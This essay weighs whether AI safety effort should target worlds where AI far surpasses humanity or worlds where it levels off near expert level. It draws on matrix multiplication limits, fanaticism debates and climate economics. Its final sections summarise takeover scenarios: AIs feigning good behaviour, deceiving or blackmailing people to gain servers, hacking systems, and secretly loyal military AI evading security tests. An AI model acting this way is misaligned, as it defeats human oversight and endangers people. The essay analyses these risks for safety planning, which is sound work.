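# Should AI safety strategy target high-ceiling worlds, where risk concentrates, or low-ceiling worlds, where actions have leverage?

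## What is an intelligence ceiling, and what choice does it pose for AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The field has limited money and staff, so people in it must choose which possible futures, or "worlds", to prepare for. That choice depends partly on how far above human ability AI can go, which nobody knows. An *intelligence ceiling* is the level of capability beyond which further improvement in AI is impossible or brings almost no extra power over the world. In a *high-ceiling world*, AI can become vastly more capable than humanity as a whole. In a *low-ceiling world*, AI levels off near, or moderately above, the best human experts.

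If AI levels off near the level of the best human experts, other experts can still check most of its work, and precautions such as monitoring and human sign-off have a decent chance of working. If AI far surpasses humans, precautions that rely on a person noticing a problem are much less useful. Some safety work helps in both cases, but much of it helps far more in one than in the other, so people disagree about which case to target.

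An intelligence ceiling can be a limit on ability at a task or a limit on power over the world, and the first doesn't always imply the second. Any bright child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even the smartest possible machine could only draw against that child. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives two reasons why there might be little room above humans at a given task. Either people already do it almost perfectly, or it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. But a ceiling on one task doesn't determine how much power an AI could gain, because power depends on many skills. AI Impacts argues that humans may not be at much of a disadvantage if they are near the ceiling on many of the skills that matter, but that the disadvantage would be serious if they are far below it on many important ones.

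### Timing, speed and alignment

How high the ceiling is and when advanced AI will arrive are separate questions, though people often confuse them. AI could reach a low ceiling in a year or a high one in a century, so we couldn't infer the height from the date.

The speed of AI progress is also separate from its ceiling. AI that helps design better AI might improve very quickly and then stop at a modest level, or it might improve for decades towards a very high one. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much room for progress physics leaves, and add that progress could slow long before the limit because of diminishing returns or regulation.

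*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, rather than goals that merely produced the right behaviour during training. It is separate from the ceiling, which limits what AI could do whatever its goals. A vastly superhuman system might be easy to align, in which case a high ceiling would be mostly good news. A system no better than a skilled human hacker might be badly misaligned and do a lot of damage. People who expect a high ceiling often also expect progress to be fast and alignment to be hard. Each of these claims needs its own argument, though there may be good reasons to believe all three together.

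### A ceiling in one domain: matrix multiplication

People rarely know exactly where a ceiling is. Since November 2026 there has been a very clear case in matrix multiplication, a basic computing operation that multiplies two grids of numbers.

Each entry in the product combines a row of one grid with a column of the other. For grids with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries. Researchers compare methods by this power of n. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because every method has to produce n² entries.

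For centuries people thought the exponent for matrix multiplication could not go below 3. In 1969, Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). A large matrix can be divided into a two-by-two arrangement of blocks, so the same method works on the blocks and on the smaller blocks within them. Doubling the matrix size n then takes seven times as much work instead of eight, which gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of refinement lowered the record to 2.371339 and then 2.371177, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026).

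OpenAI's AI lowered that record in the autumn of 2026, first to below 2.258 and then, in early October, to 9/4, or 2.25. Outside mathematicians soon produced their own versions of the proof. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it to every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could do better than 9/4. At that point 9/4 was the limit of one technique, and a different technique might still have brought the record closer to 2.

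On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method of matrix multiplication can beat an exponent of 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the strategy. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether the items in a list are all different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method exists. The proof of the exponent is also in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of that proof, which passed two separate checking programs.

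For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes about 10¹⁸ steps, the best human method about 10¹⁴·², and the best possible method about 10¹³·⁵. So AI improved on the human record by a factor of about five, and no mind will improve much on AI's result. If ω had been 2, a further speedup of about thirty times would have been possible.

Many researchers expected the value to be 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence in this over the decades, though he saw no strong argument either way. He was less shocked by the value than by AI's ability to prove any lower limit above 2. This history should make people cautious about guessing at ceilings. The long stall near 2.37 could easily have been mistaken for a ceiling, while the popular guess of 2 overestimated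 how much improvement was possible.

Usually we know much less precisely where a limit lies. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof about the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n matrix, similar to the determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any polynomial in n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than the proofs show is necessary. We now know that this task has a ceiling, and that it lies somewhere in the very wide gap between these two bounds.

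The matrix result also shows that ability does not always bring power. AI took a central problem of computer science to its absolute limit, but, as Maier points out, practical computing is unchanged.

### Limits on prediction

Chaotic systems have another sort of ceiling. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so an approximate measurement soon becomes useless for forecasting. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly this happens in pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, so an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as wide as a disk. Predicting one more bounce requires a measurement five times as precise. Quantum mechanics limits how precise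 measurements can get, and more intelligence cannot supply the missing information.

The same may be true of more important systems than pinball. Weather forecasts fail after about two weeks. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic, even a superintelligence could not plan its interactions with a person in detail far in advance, which would make some kinds of manipulation harder. It is unclear how much of human behaviour is chaotic.

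The usual reply is that power depends more on control than on prediction. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that the better an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Good pinball players, for example, catch the ball on the flippers, aim for ramps that return it safely, and keep it away from the part of the table where its path is unpredictable. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. This seems right for an agent that can keep watching and correcting, because it needs to see only a short way ahead. Chaos is most limiting for an agent that must commit to a long plan and can't adjust it. So chaos firmly limits forecasting but limits power much less.

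### How much room is there overall?

The case for a ceiling far above human intelligence starts with hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, completing about 27 years of thought per day. It would also never sleep, and it could copy itself and share experiences among the copies. Yudkowsky and Soares add that small advantages may be enough, since groups of humans with modest leads in technology and planning, such as the Spanish conquistadors,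 came to dominate others.

The speed calculation estimates what physics permits and is explicitly not a prediction of what a simulated neuron would need. It also applies only to thought. Experiments, factories and other people would not speed up 10,000 times just because the planner did. The point about small advantages requires only a ceiling somewhat above the human level.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the distance to physical limits in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of *effective compute*, the amount of computation adjusted for how well software and chips use it. For software, they compared a human lifetime of learning, which takes about 10²⁴ operations, with the 10²⁹ projected for training GPT-6. If the operations are equally useful, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. The brain is hardly optimal either, since people spend little of their lives studying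 and evolution is a blind search, so they allow another four to twelve. That puts the midpoint for software at about 13. Better chips might add six, and building more chips within Earth's energy supply might add five, for a total of about 24. Capturing all of the sun's output would raise the total to about 33. They call this a rough research note, and every step involves some guesswork.

Whether 33 orders of magnitude of physical room makes the ceiling look boundless or merely high depends on how much ability each one adds, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the estimate that the whole human range, some 90 IQ points, corresponds to about two orders of magnitude of effective training compute. On that basis, each factor of ten adds about 45 points, and the full 33 would add around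 1,500. The post concludes that an IQ of 3,000, which forum users sometimes mention, may be out of reach even for a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star. IQ is a ranking among humans, however, so scores like these have no settled meaning.

There is even less evidence about how much power a given level of ability brings, which probably differs by field. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that the physics of energy production is so constrained and so well understood that a superintelligence would probably build something humans had at least considered. In other fields, humans may have explored very little of what is possible. Researchers can find limits for individual tasks, by proof or by measuring how fast errors grow, but no theorem covers "power over the world", and it is hard to see what one would look like.

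Recent progress slightly narrows the uncertainty about where the ceiling lies. AI has already surpassed the best human work in mathematics, so the ceiling there is above human level. It is unclear whether the same is true in other areas. Aaronson writes that the past week was much like what he had imagined the start of an AI singularity would be, and he hopes it will be a singularity only for people who work on hard mathematical problems.

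### Three quantities and two arguments

People who plan safety work can't wait to find out how high the ceiling is, so they need three quantities. *Credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim, such as 20% that the ceiling is high. *Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe if the world is of a given kind. *Leverage* is how much a unit of effort, such as one more researcher for a year, changes the probability of a good outcome in that kind of world. Leverage doesn't necessarily rise with conditional risk, since extra work may achieve almost nothing in a very dangerous world and a lot in a fairly safe one.

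The *risk-concentration argument* is that effort should go to high-ceiling worlds because most of the total risk lies there. Catastrophe is much more likely if AI can far surpass humanity than if it levels off near the best experts, so high-ceiling worlds can account for most of the risk even if a high ceiling is unlikely.

According to the *leverage argument*, effort should go to the worlds where it changes outcomes most, even if less of the risk lies there. In the most dangerous worlds, catastrophe may be unavoidable. In one common model, the chance of success rises with effort along an S-shaped curve, so extra work helps most where the odds are about even.

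## Why might a small credence in vastly superhuman AI dominate planning?

The risk-concentration argument has three premises:

1. The ceiling may be high, even if a low one is more likely.
2. Catastrophe is far more likely in a high-ceiling world than in a low-ceiling one.
3. Effort to prevent catastrophe should go to the worlds that hold most of the risk.

If the gap in the second premise is wide enough, it follows that high-ceiling worlds should get most of the effort. People who prefer the leverage argument reject the third premise. But the argument can also fail before that, either because the credence in a high ceiling is too small or because planning shouldn't rest on such a small credence.

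### How the risk divides between worlds

A world's contribution to total risk is its credence, c, times its conditional risk, r. Dividing by the sum over all worlds gives its share:

share of world i = cᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼrⱼ

Suppose, for illustration, that a planner has a 20% credence in a high ceiling and an 80% credence in a low one. The planner thinks humanity would have a 5% chance of surviving under the high ceiling and a 97% chance under the low one.

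| World | Credence | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ceiling | 20% | 95% | 19 percentage points | 89% |
| Low ceiling | 80% | 3% | 2.4 percentage points | 11% |

The total risk is 21.4%, and the high-ceiling world accounts for 19 of those 21.4 percentage points. So about 89% of the risk comes from the high-ceiling world, even though this planner thinks a low ceiling is four times as likely. If the planner learned only that a catastrophe had happened, they should therefore be about 89% confident that the ceiling had been high.

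The reason for this result is easier to see in odds. The planner starts with odds of 1 to 4 on a high ceiling. Catastrophe is about 32 times as likely with a high ceiling as with a low one (95% against 3%), and a quarter of 32 is 8, so high-ceiling worlds carry about 8 times as much of the risk as low-ceiling worlds.

That factor of 32 can make up for a fairly small credence in a high ceiling, but not for an arbitrarily small one. With the same conditional risks, high-ceiling worlds account for 78% of the total risk at a 10% credence, a little over 60% at 5%, half at about 3%, 24% at 1%, and only 3% at 0.1%.

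The result also depends heavily on the risk in the low-ceiling world, which many people would put higher than 3%. If that risk is 20%, the high-ceiling share in the original example falls from 89% to 54%. If it is zero, all the risk lies in the high-ceiling world, however unlikely that world is, even if the total risk is tiny, so a planner needs to look at the total as well as the shares.

### Wentworth's version of the argument

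The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the same inference in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this trial and error works for AI alignment, we probably survive. He concludes that AI kills us mostly in worlds where trial and error fails, and that people who want to improve humanity's chances should mostly work on those worlds.

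Wentworth sorts worlds by whether trial and error works, rather than by how high the ceiling is. He mentions two well-known ways it could fail: AI capability might jump so suddenly that the first system past the jump has to be right first time, or an AI might behave well in tests to deceive its testers. Most of the post is about more ordinary failures. In one example, a software executive rewards developers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard, so the developers make the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks the same flaw affects *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they rate highly. RLHF fixes some problems but favours whatever problems the raters tend to overlook.

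People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. Or the harm may take too long to appear, as with leaded petrol, which ran well in engines and damaged people's brains over decades.

Few of these failures require a vastly superhuman AI. Wentworth points out that RLHF can hide problems even in weak systems, and that large organisations hide problems all the time. He thinks hidden problems haven't killed us yet because it is hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century human capabilities. The ceiling matters to his argument because a hidden problem can do more damage as AI becomes more capable. But hidden problems could be fatal in a low-ceiling world too, since AI moderately above the best experts might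 already be capable enough.

A critic in the comments objected that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy. The critic argued that trial and error can work to varying degrees and that we survive above some threshold, so research on a method like RLHF moves us towards that threshold and might carry us over it. Wentworth replied that such research makes no difference even in worlds where RLHF is good enough. In those worlds, he argued, customers complain about faulty AI products, engineers log the faults and companies train them away without any help from alignment researchers.

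The critic answered that there are worlds in the middle, where RLHF works only because people researched it heavily in advance, or where finding failures early leads to better methods. Wentworth thought such worlds were rare enough to ignore. He wrote that it would take a strange accident for ordinary commercial trial and error to fall short but a little extra work from researchers to be enough.

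The critic also noticed that Wentworth elsewhere put the probability that trial and error fails close to 1. That leaves hardly any probability for the easy worlds, so the contrast between easy and hard worlds adds little to the argument. Wentworth conceded this and said he had been looking for the argument with the fewest assumptions. The critic advised aiming for worlds where we succeed or fail by a small margin, which might be right even if those worlds were only 5% of the total.

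Wentworth's reply is convincing for faults that annoy customers, but less so for faults that a customer would never notice and a researcher could find with some effort. Those are the middle cases, and it isn't obvious that they are rare. Another commenter pointed out that people can often reformulate a problem that looks hard to iterate on so that they can test solutions. Someone agreed in reply that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and gave this as the central reason for studying the inner workings of models. If that research succeeds, trial and error will work in some worlds where it would otherwise have failed.

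A better framing, from a further comment, is that trial and error probably finds a solution eventually, if there is one, but an irreversible catastrophe may come before people have had enough attempts. How many attempts we get and how many we need are both matters of degree. Wentworth's inference is strong if we probably need either very few attempts or far more than we could get. His post supports this with analogies, which show that trial and error can fail but not how often it narrowly fails.

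### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Some people suspect that the risk-concentration argument is a trick, because if a 20% chance of a terrible world can dominate planning, perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently terrible world can too.

The standard illustration is Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger without a gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger sum. Pascal gives him a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, and Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the larger promise much harder to believe. So the mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the probability that he has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so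 the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days of life. Pascal's expected gain is then 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

In Pascal's mugging, Pascal loses to the mugger because he maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. However low his credence that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can promise a payoff large enough to outweigh it. Bostrom credits the problem's name to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

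*Fanaticism* is the principle behind Pascal's mistake, if it is one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it roughly as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that getting V with probability ε is better than getting v for certain. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain by paying for bednets or fund speculative research that might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

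Most people find it absurd to let a very small probability dominate a decision. Wilkinson defends doing so, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are so bad. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. A strong feeling that a probability is too small to matter is therefore weak evidence that it is.

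The other reason to take fanaticism seriously is that the alternatives are also unattractive. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than one time in 10²¹, and dies that night.

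Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three bad features. On a *reckless* theory, it can be right to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. On a *timid* theory, it can be right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The same problem arises for losses, which matter more for safety planning. On a timid theory, it can be right to refuse a deal that greatly reduces suffering because it slightly raises the chance of some suffering. Beckstead and Thomas think the case against timidity is, if anything, stronger for losses.

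One way to avoid recklessness is to put an upper limit on value. But then the worth of extra happy lives depends on how close the world already is to the limit, and so on how many happy lives there have been in remote times and places. What a donor should do today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this kind of argument, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a version of it against objections from Russell and others. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, arguing that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these gambles unranked rather than insist that the safe option is always better.

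The most direct way to keep very small probabilities from dominating a plan is to ignore them. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating them as zero, whatever the stakes. But small risks can add up over repeated choices. The risk of dying on a 500-mile drive is about one in a million, or about one in 500 million per mile. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100 million would never fasten a seatbelt for a one-mile trip, however many such trips they made. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends Monton's approach, suggests judging repeated choices together. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is too high to treat as zero.

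### Is the risk-concentration argument fanatical?

In its basic form, the argument can't be fanatical, because its stakes can't grow the way the mugger's can. In the two-world example, the loss is the same in both worlds and only its probability differs. No probability can exceed 100%, so the risk in the high-ceiling world can be at most about 33 times the 3% risk in the low-ceiling world. At a credence of one in a trillion, the high-ceiling world would account for about three parts in a hundred billion of the total risk, and the planner could ignore it.

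The argument becomes fanatical if the planner also counts how much each catastrophe would destroy. A high ceiling might make possible a much larger future, with people or other minds spread over many stars, so a catastrophe in that world would destroy far more. Suppose the future at stake under a high ceiling is a billion times more valuable. Even a credence of one in a million would give the high-ceiling world practically all of the expected loss, and one could always imagine a larger future to offset a smaller credence. Planners need an answer to Pascal's mugging if they weigh catastrophes this way, but not if they only want to make catastrophe less likely.

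Tiny probabilities could also enter even if a high ceiling is quite likely, because the chance that any one person's contribution prevents a catastrophe may be minute. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a new version of Pascal's mugging from plausible claims about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act, such as buying a stranger a pint, affects it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites a conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have roughly a 10⁻⁵ chance of averting disaster. That chance seems too large to round down to zero, but if it is divided evenly across the spending, a $10 donation has about a one in 10 trillion chance of averting disaster.

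The essay answers that the donation should be judged as part of everything humanity spends on the problem. A commenter doubted this, since people have much more influence over their own later seatbelt use than over humanity's strategy. That objection is reasonable for lone donors, but it is weaker for people who divide a large budget or a whole field's effort between worlds, because the relevant probability for them is the one for the whole budget.

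### The climate economists' version of the dispute

Economists had a very similar debate about climate change. Martin Weitzman of Harvard started it with *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was very roughly a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He thought these extremes might matter more for policy than the likely outcomes.

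Weitzman's calculation shows how a small added feedback can make unlikely extremes much larger. Without feedback, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. If a fraction g of any warming feeds back as further warming, the total is 1.2/(1 − g). Averaging 22 studies, Weitzman put about a 5% chance on warming above 7°C, which corresponds to a g of about 0.83. But warming also releases methane and carbon dioxide from thawing soils, and he used an estimate that this adds 0.067 to g. The warming with a 5% chance of being exceeded then rises from 7°C to 11.5°C, and the warming with a 1% chance rises from 10°C to 22.6°C.

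Weitzman's more general result, the *dismal theorem*, concerns distributions with *fat tails*, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The economist Robert Pindyck explains it in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010). Suppose warming follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. With limited data, it could be wider than it looks, and a forecast that allows for this has a fat tail. In a standard economic model, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as total consumption approaches zero. Combined with the fat tail, this can make the expected benefit of reducing warming infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost all of its income to reduce it even slightly.

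Pindyck illustrates this with two distributions that agree on the chance of warming above 4.5°C but differ greatly beyond it.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

In his simple model, T degrees of warming make an extra unit of consumption (1 + T)² times as valuable as it is today. With the thin tail, the average is 13 times today's value. With the fat tail, the probability density falls in proportion to (1 + T)^(−7/3). Multiplying by (1 + T)² leaves (1 + T)^(−1/3), which shrinks so slowly that the average over all temperatures is infinite.

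Neither economist thought society should spend everything it has on the climate. Weitzman kept his model finite by putting a very large but limited value on the survival of civilisation, and warned that the answer then depends heavily on that value. Pindyck argued that once the value of consumption has a limit, a fat tail no longer determines how much to spend. In some of his examples, the thin-tailed distribution justifies spending more than the fat-tailed one. He also thought that if there was a significant chance of a near-existential threat that people could do something about, they should act without needing complicated theory to justify it.

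William Nordhaus, another economist, criticized the infinite version in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), using the example of a killer asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. On the standard model, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is a form of Pascal's mugging. Nordhaus instead distinguished weak from strong *tail dominance*. Suppose officials set a building code by considering earthquakes that happen once a century, then once a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. Tail dominance is weak if the rarer earthquakes change the code a lot but it eventually settles, and strong if each rarer earthquake requires another change, so that the code never settles. He concluded that nobody had yet found a convincing real case of strong tail dominance.

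Weitzman thought tails were fat because we can learn little from experience about conditions far outside what we have observed. That reasoning applies well to AI. There has never been an AI vastly more capable than humanity, so we have no direct evidence about whether one is possible or what it would do. That makes it hard to justify a credence very close to zero (or to one). Weitzman's infinities don't carry over, because the basic risk-concentration argument, a case of weak tail dominance, uses only probabilities.

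Nordhaus also objected that the dismal theorem contains no policies, which is more damaging to the argument's third premise. The theorem describes how bad things might get, but a decision depends on how much some action would improve them. If an asteroid could do unlimited damage and nothing could prevent the worst impacts, those impacts would be irrelevant to policy. Pindyck makes the same point about insurance, which is worth buying only if it shifts the distribution of outcomes enough to justify its cost. So if nothing anyone does would change the outcome in high-ceiling worlds, the fact that they contain 89% of the risk is no reason to work on them.

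Pindyck adds that money spent on avoiding one catastrophe can't be spent on avoiding another. If society would pay 10% of its income to avoid each of twelve possible catastrophes considered alone, paying that much for all of them would take 120% of its income. Even if high-ceiling worlds contain a large share of the risk from AI, that doesn't by itself show that preparing for them should be funded ahead of work on other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

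### What credences do people hold?

Whether the Pascalian worry applies to AI in practice depends on how likely people think a high ceiling is. Forecasters usually estimate when AI will pass some human standard, not how high the ceiling is.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

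Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. That is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also not to put too much weight on the exact percentages in any one update.

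The 35–65% forecast is for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Such AI could still level off moderately above those experts, as in a low-ceiling world, so the forecast is not a credence in a high ceiling. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reserves "superintelligence" for AI that is *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A high ceiling is higher still, because it compares AI with humanity as a whole. The forecast also doesn't set an upper limit on credence in a high ceiling, because it excludes AI developed later.

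The forecast can still help set a lower bound on a reasonable credence. In the two-world example, the high-ceiling world holds at least half of the risk as long as its credence is above 3%. Someone who accepts a 50% chance that AI beats top experts before 2028 could keep their credence in a high ceiling below 3% only if they were at least 94% sure that AI which had already passed the experts would never get far beyond them. Across the forecasters' range of 35–65%, the required confidence is between about 91% and 95%. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence, given how much room for improvement the physical estimates of Davidson and colleagues leave.

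Other well-known commentators have also changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano's warning is about danger and timing, not how capable AI will become, since an AI might not need to be vastly superhuman to take over. Patel's forecast is more relevant to whether AI will become vastly superhuman, though "superintelligence" can mean anything from clearly better than the best humans to better than all of humanity combined. These commentators follow AI closely and speak about it in public, so they are not a random sample of experts, and Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

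Even so, Pascal's problem arises only at credences many orders of magnitude below anything these forecasts suggest. A 1% credence in a high ceiling is very sceptical by the standards of this debate, but it is still 100 trillion times the credence for which Bostrom's Pascal gave up his wallet. Given the conditional risks in the example, a 1% credence would still place about a quarter of the total risk in high-ceiling worlds.

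## Does catastrophic risk really concentrate in high-ceiling worlds?

All of these shares assume that the risk of catastrophe in a low-ceiling world is only 3%, but people can easily underestimate what AI could do in such a world. AI that levelled off near the ability of the best human experts would still be easy to copy, work around the clock and do most paid jobs. Researchers have described at least four ways in which AI of roughly that ability could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future.

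### Takeover by very many human-level AIs

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less hardware, so there might soon be billions of them.

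The starting number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy. With the 10²⁹ operations projected for training GPT-6 and the same running compute per copy, there would be about 30 million copies, which is still a very large workforce.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs behave well while companies install them throughout the economy. They need somewhere to run where nobody can switch them off. They might bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or fake a company's records so that its machines seem to be doing their normal work. From this base, they would make money, develop weapons and break into computer systems around the world, until they could beat everyone else combined. Keeping AIs scarce might not help, because a single escaped AI could hack or rent enough servers to start copying itself.

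Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity and leaves why they would to other posts, so his argument is about the chance that a takeover succeeds if AIs attempt it. The risk of takeover in a low-ceiling world is that chance multiplied by the chance that they attempt it. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that the workers would be useful in every sector. But the writer still finds an AI takeover plausible and doesn't think it requires that many workers.

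### Seizure of power by a small group

People who stage coups have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the country running, and any of them might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military AI systems, which would pass security tests and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. Or a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use its skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design to gain enough power to stage a coup.

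Replacing soldiers and officials requires AI (and robots) about as good as the people who now do those jobs. The exclusive-access route requires AI better than the best experts in a few fields, which could also exist in a low-ceiling world. The plotters' advantage would come mainly from nobody else having that AI.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. The risks of a coup and of an AI takeover therefore overlap, and adding them together would count some catastrophes twice.

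### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody has to attack anybody. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. AI could remove their dependence on human work and thought.

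The economy would probably change first. Firms that replaced workers with cheaper AI would outcompete firms that didn't. Wages, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60% of US output, would fall as a share of output, so people would have less to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and as it declined, producers would have less reason to make what people want.

A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them happy. Some states that depend on oil revenue already show this pattern. AI police and soldiers would also make protest less effective. Culture would lose a safeguard too. Ideologies that ruin their communities have tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that AIs spread could outlast the people it harmed.

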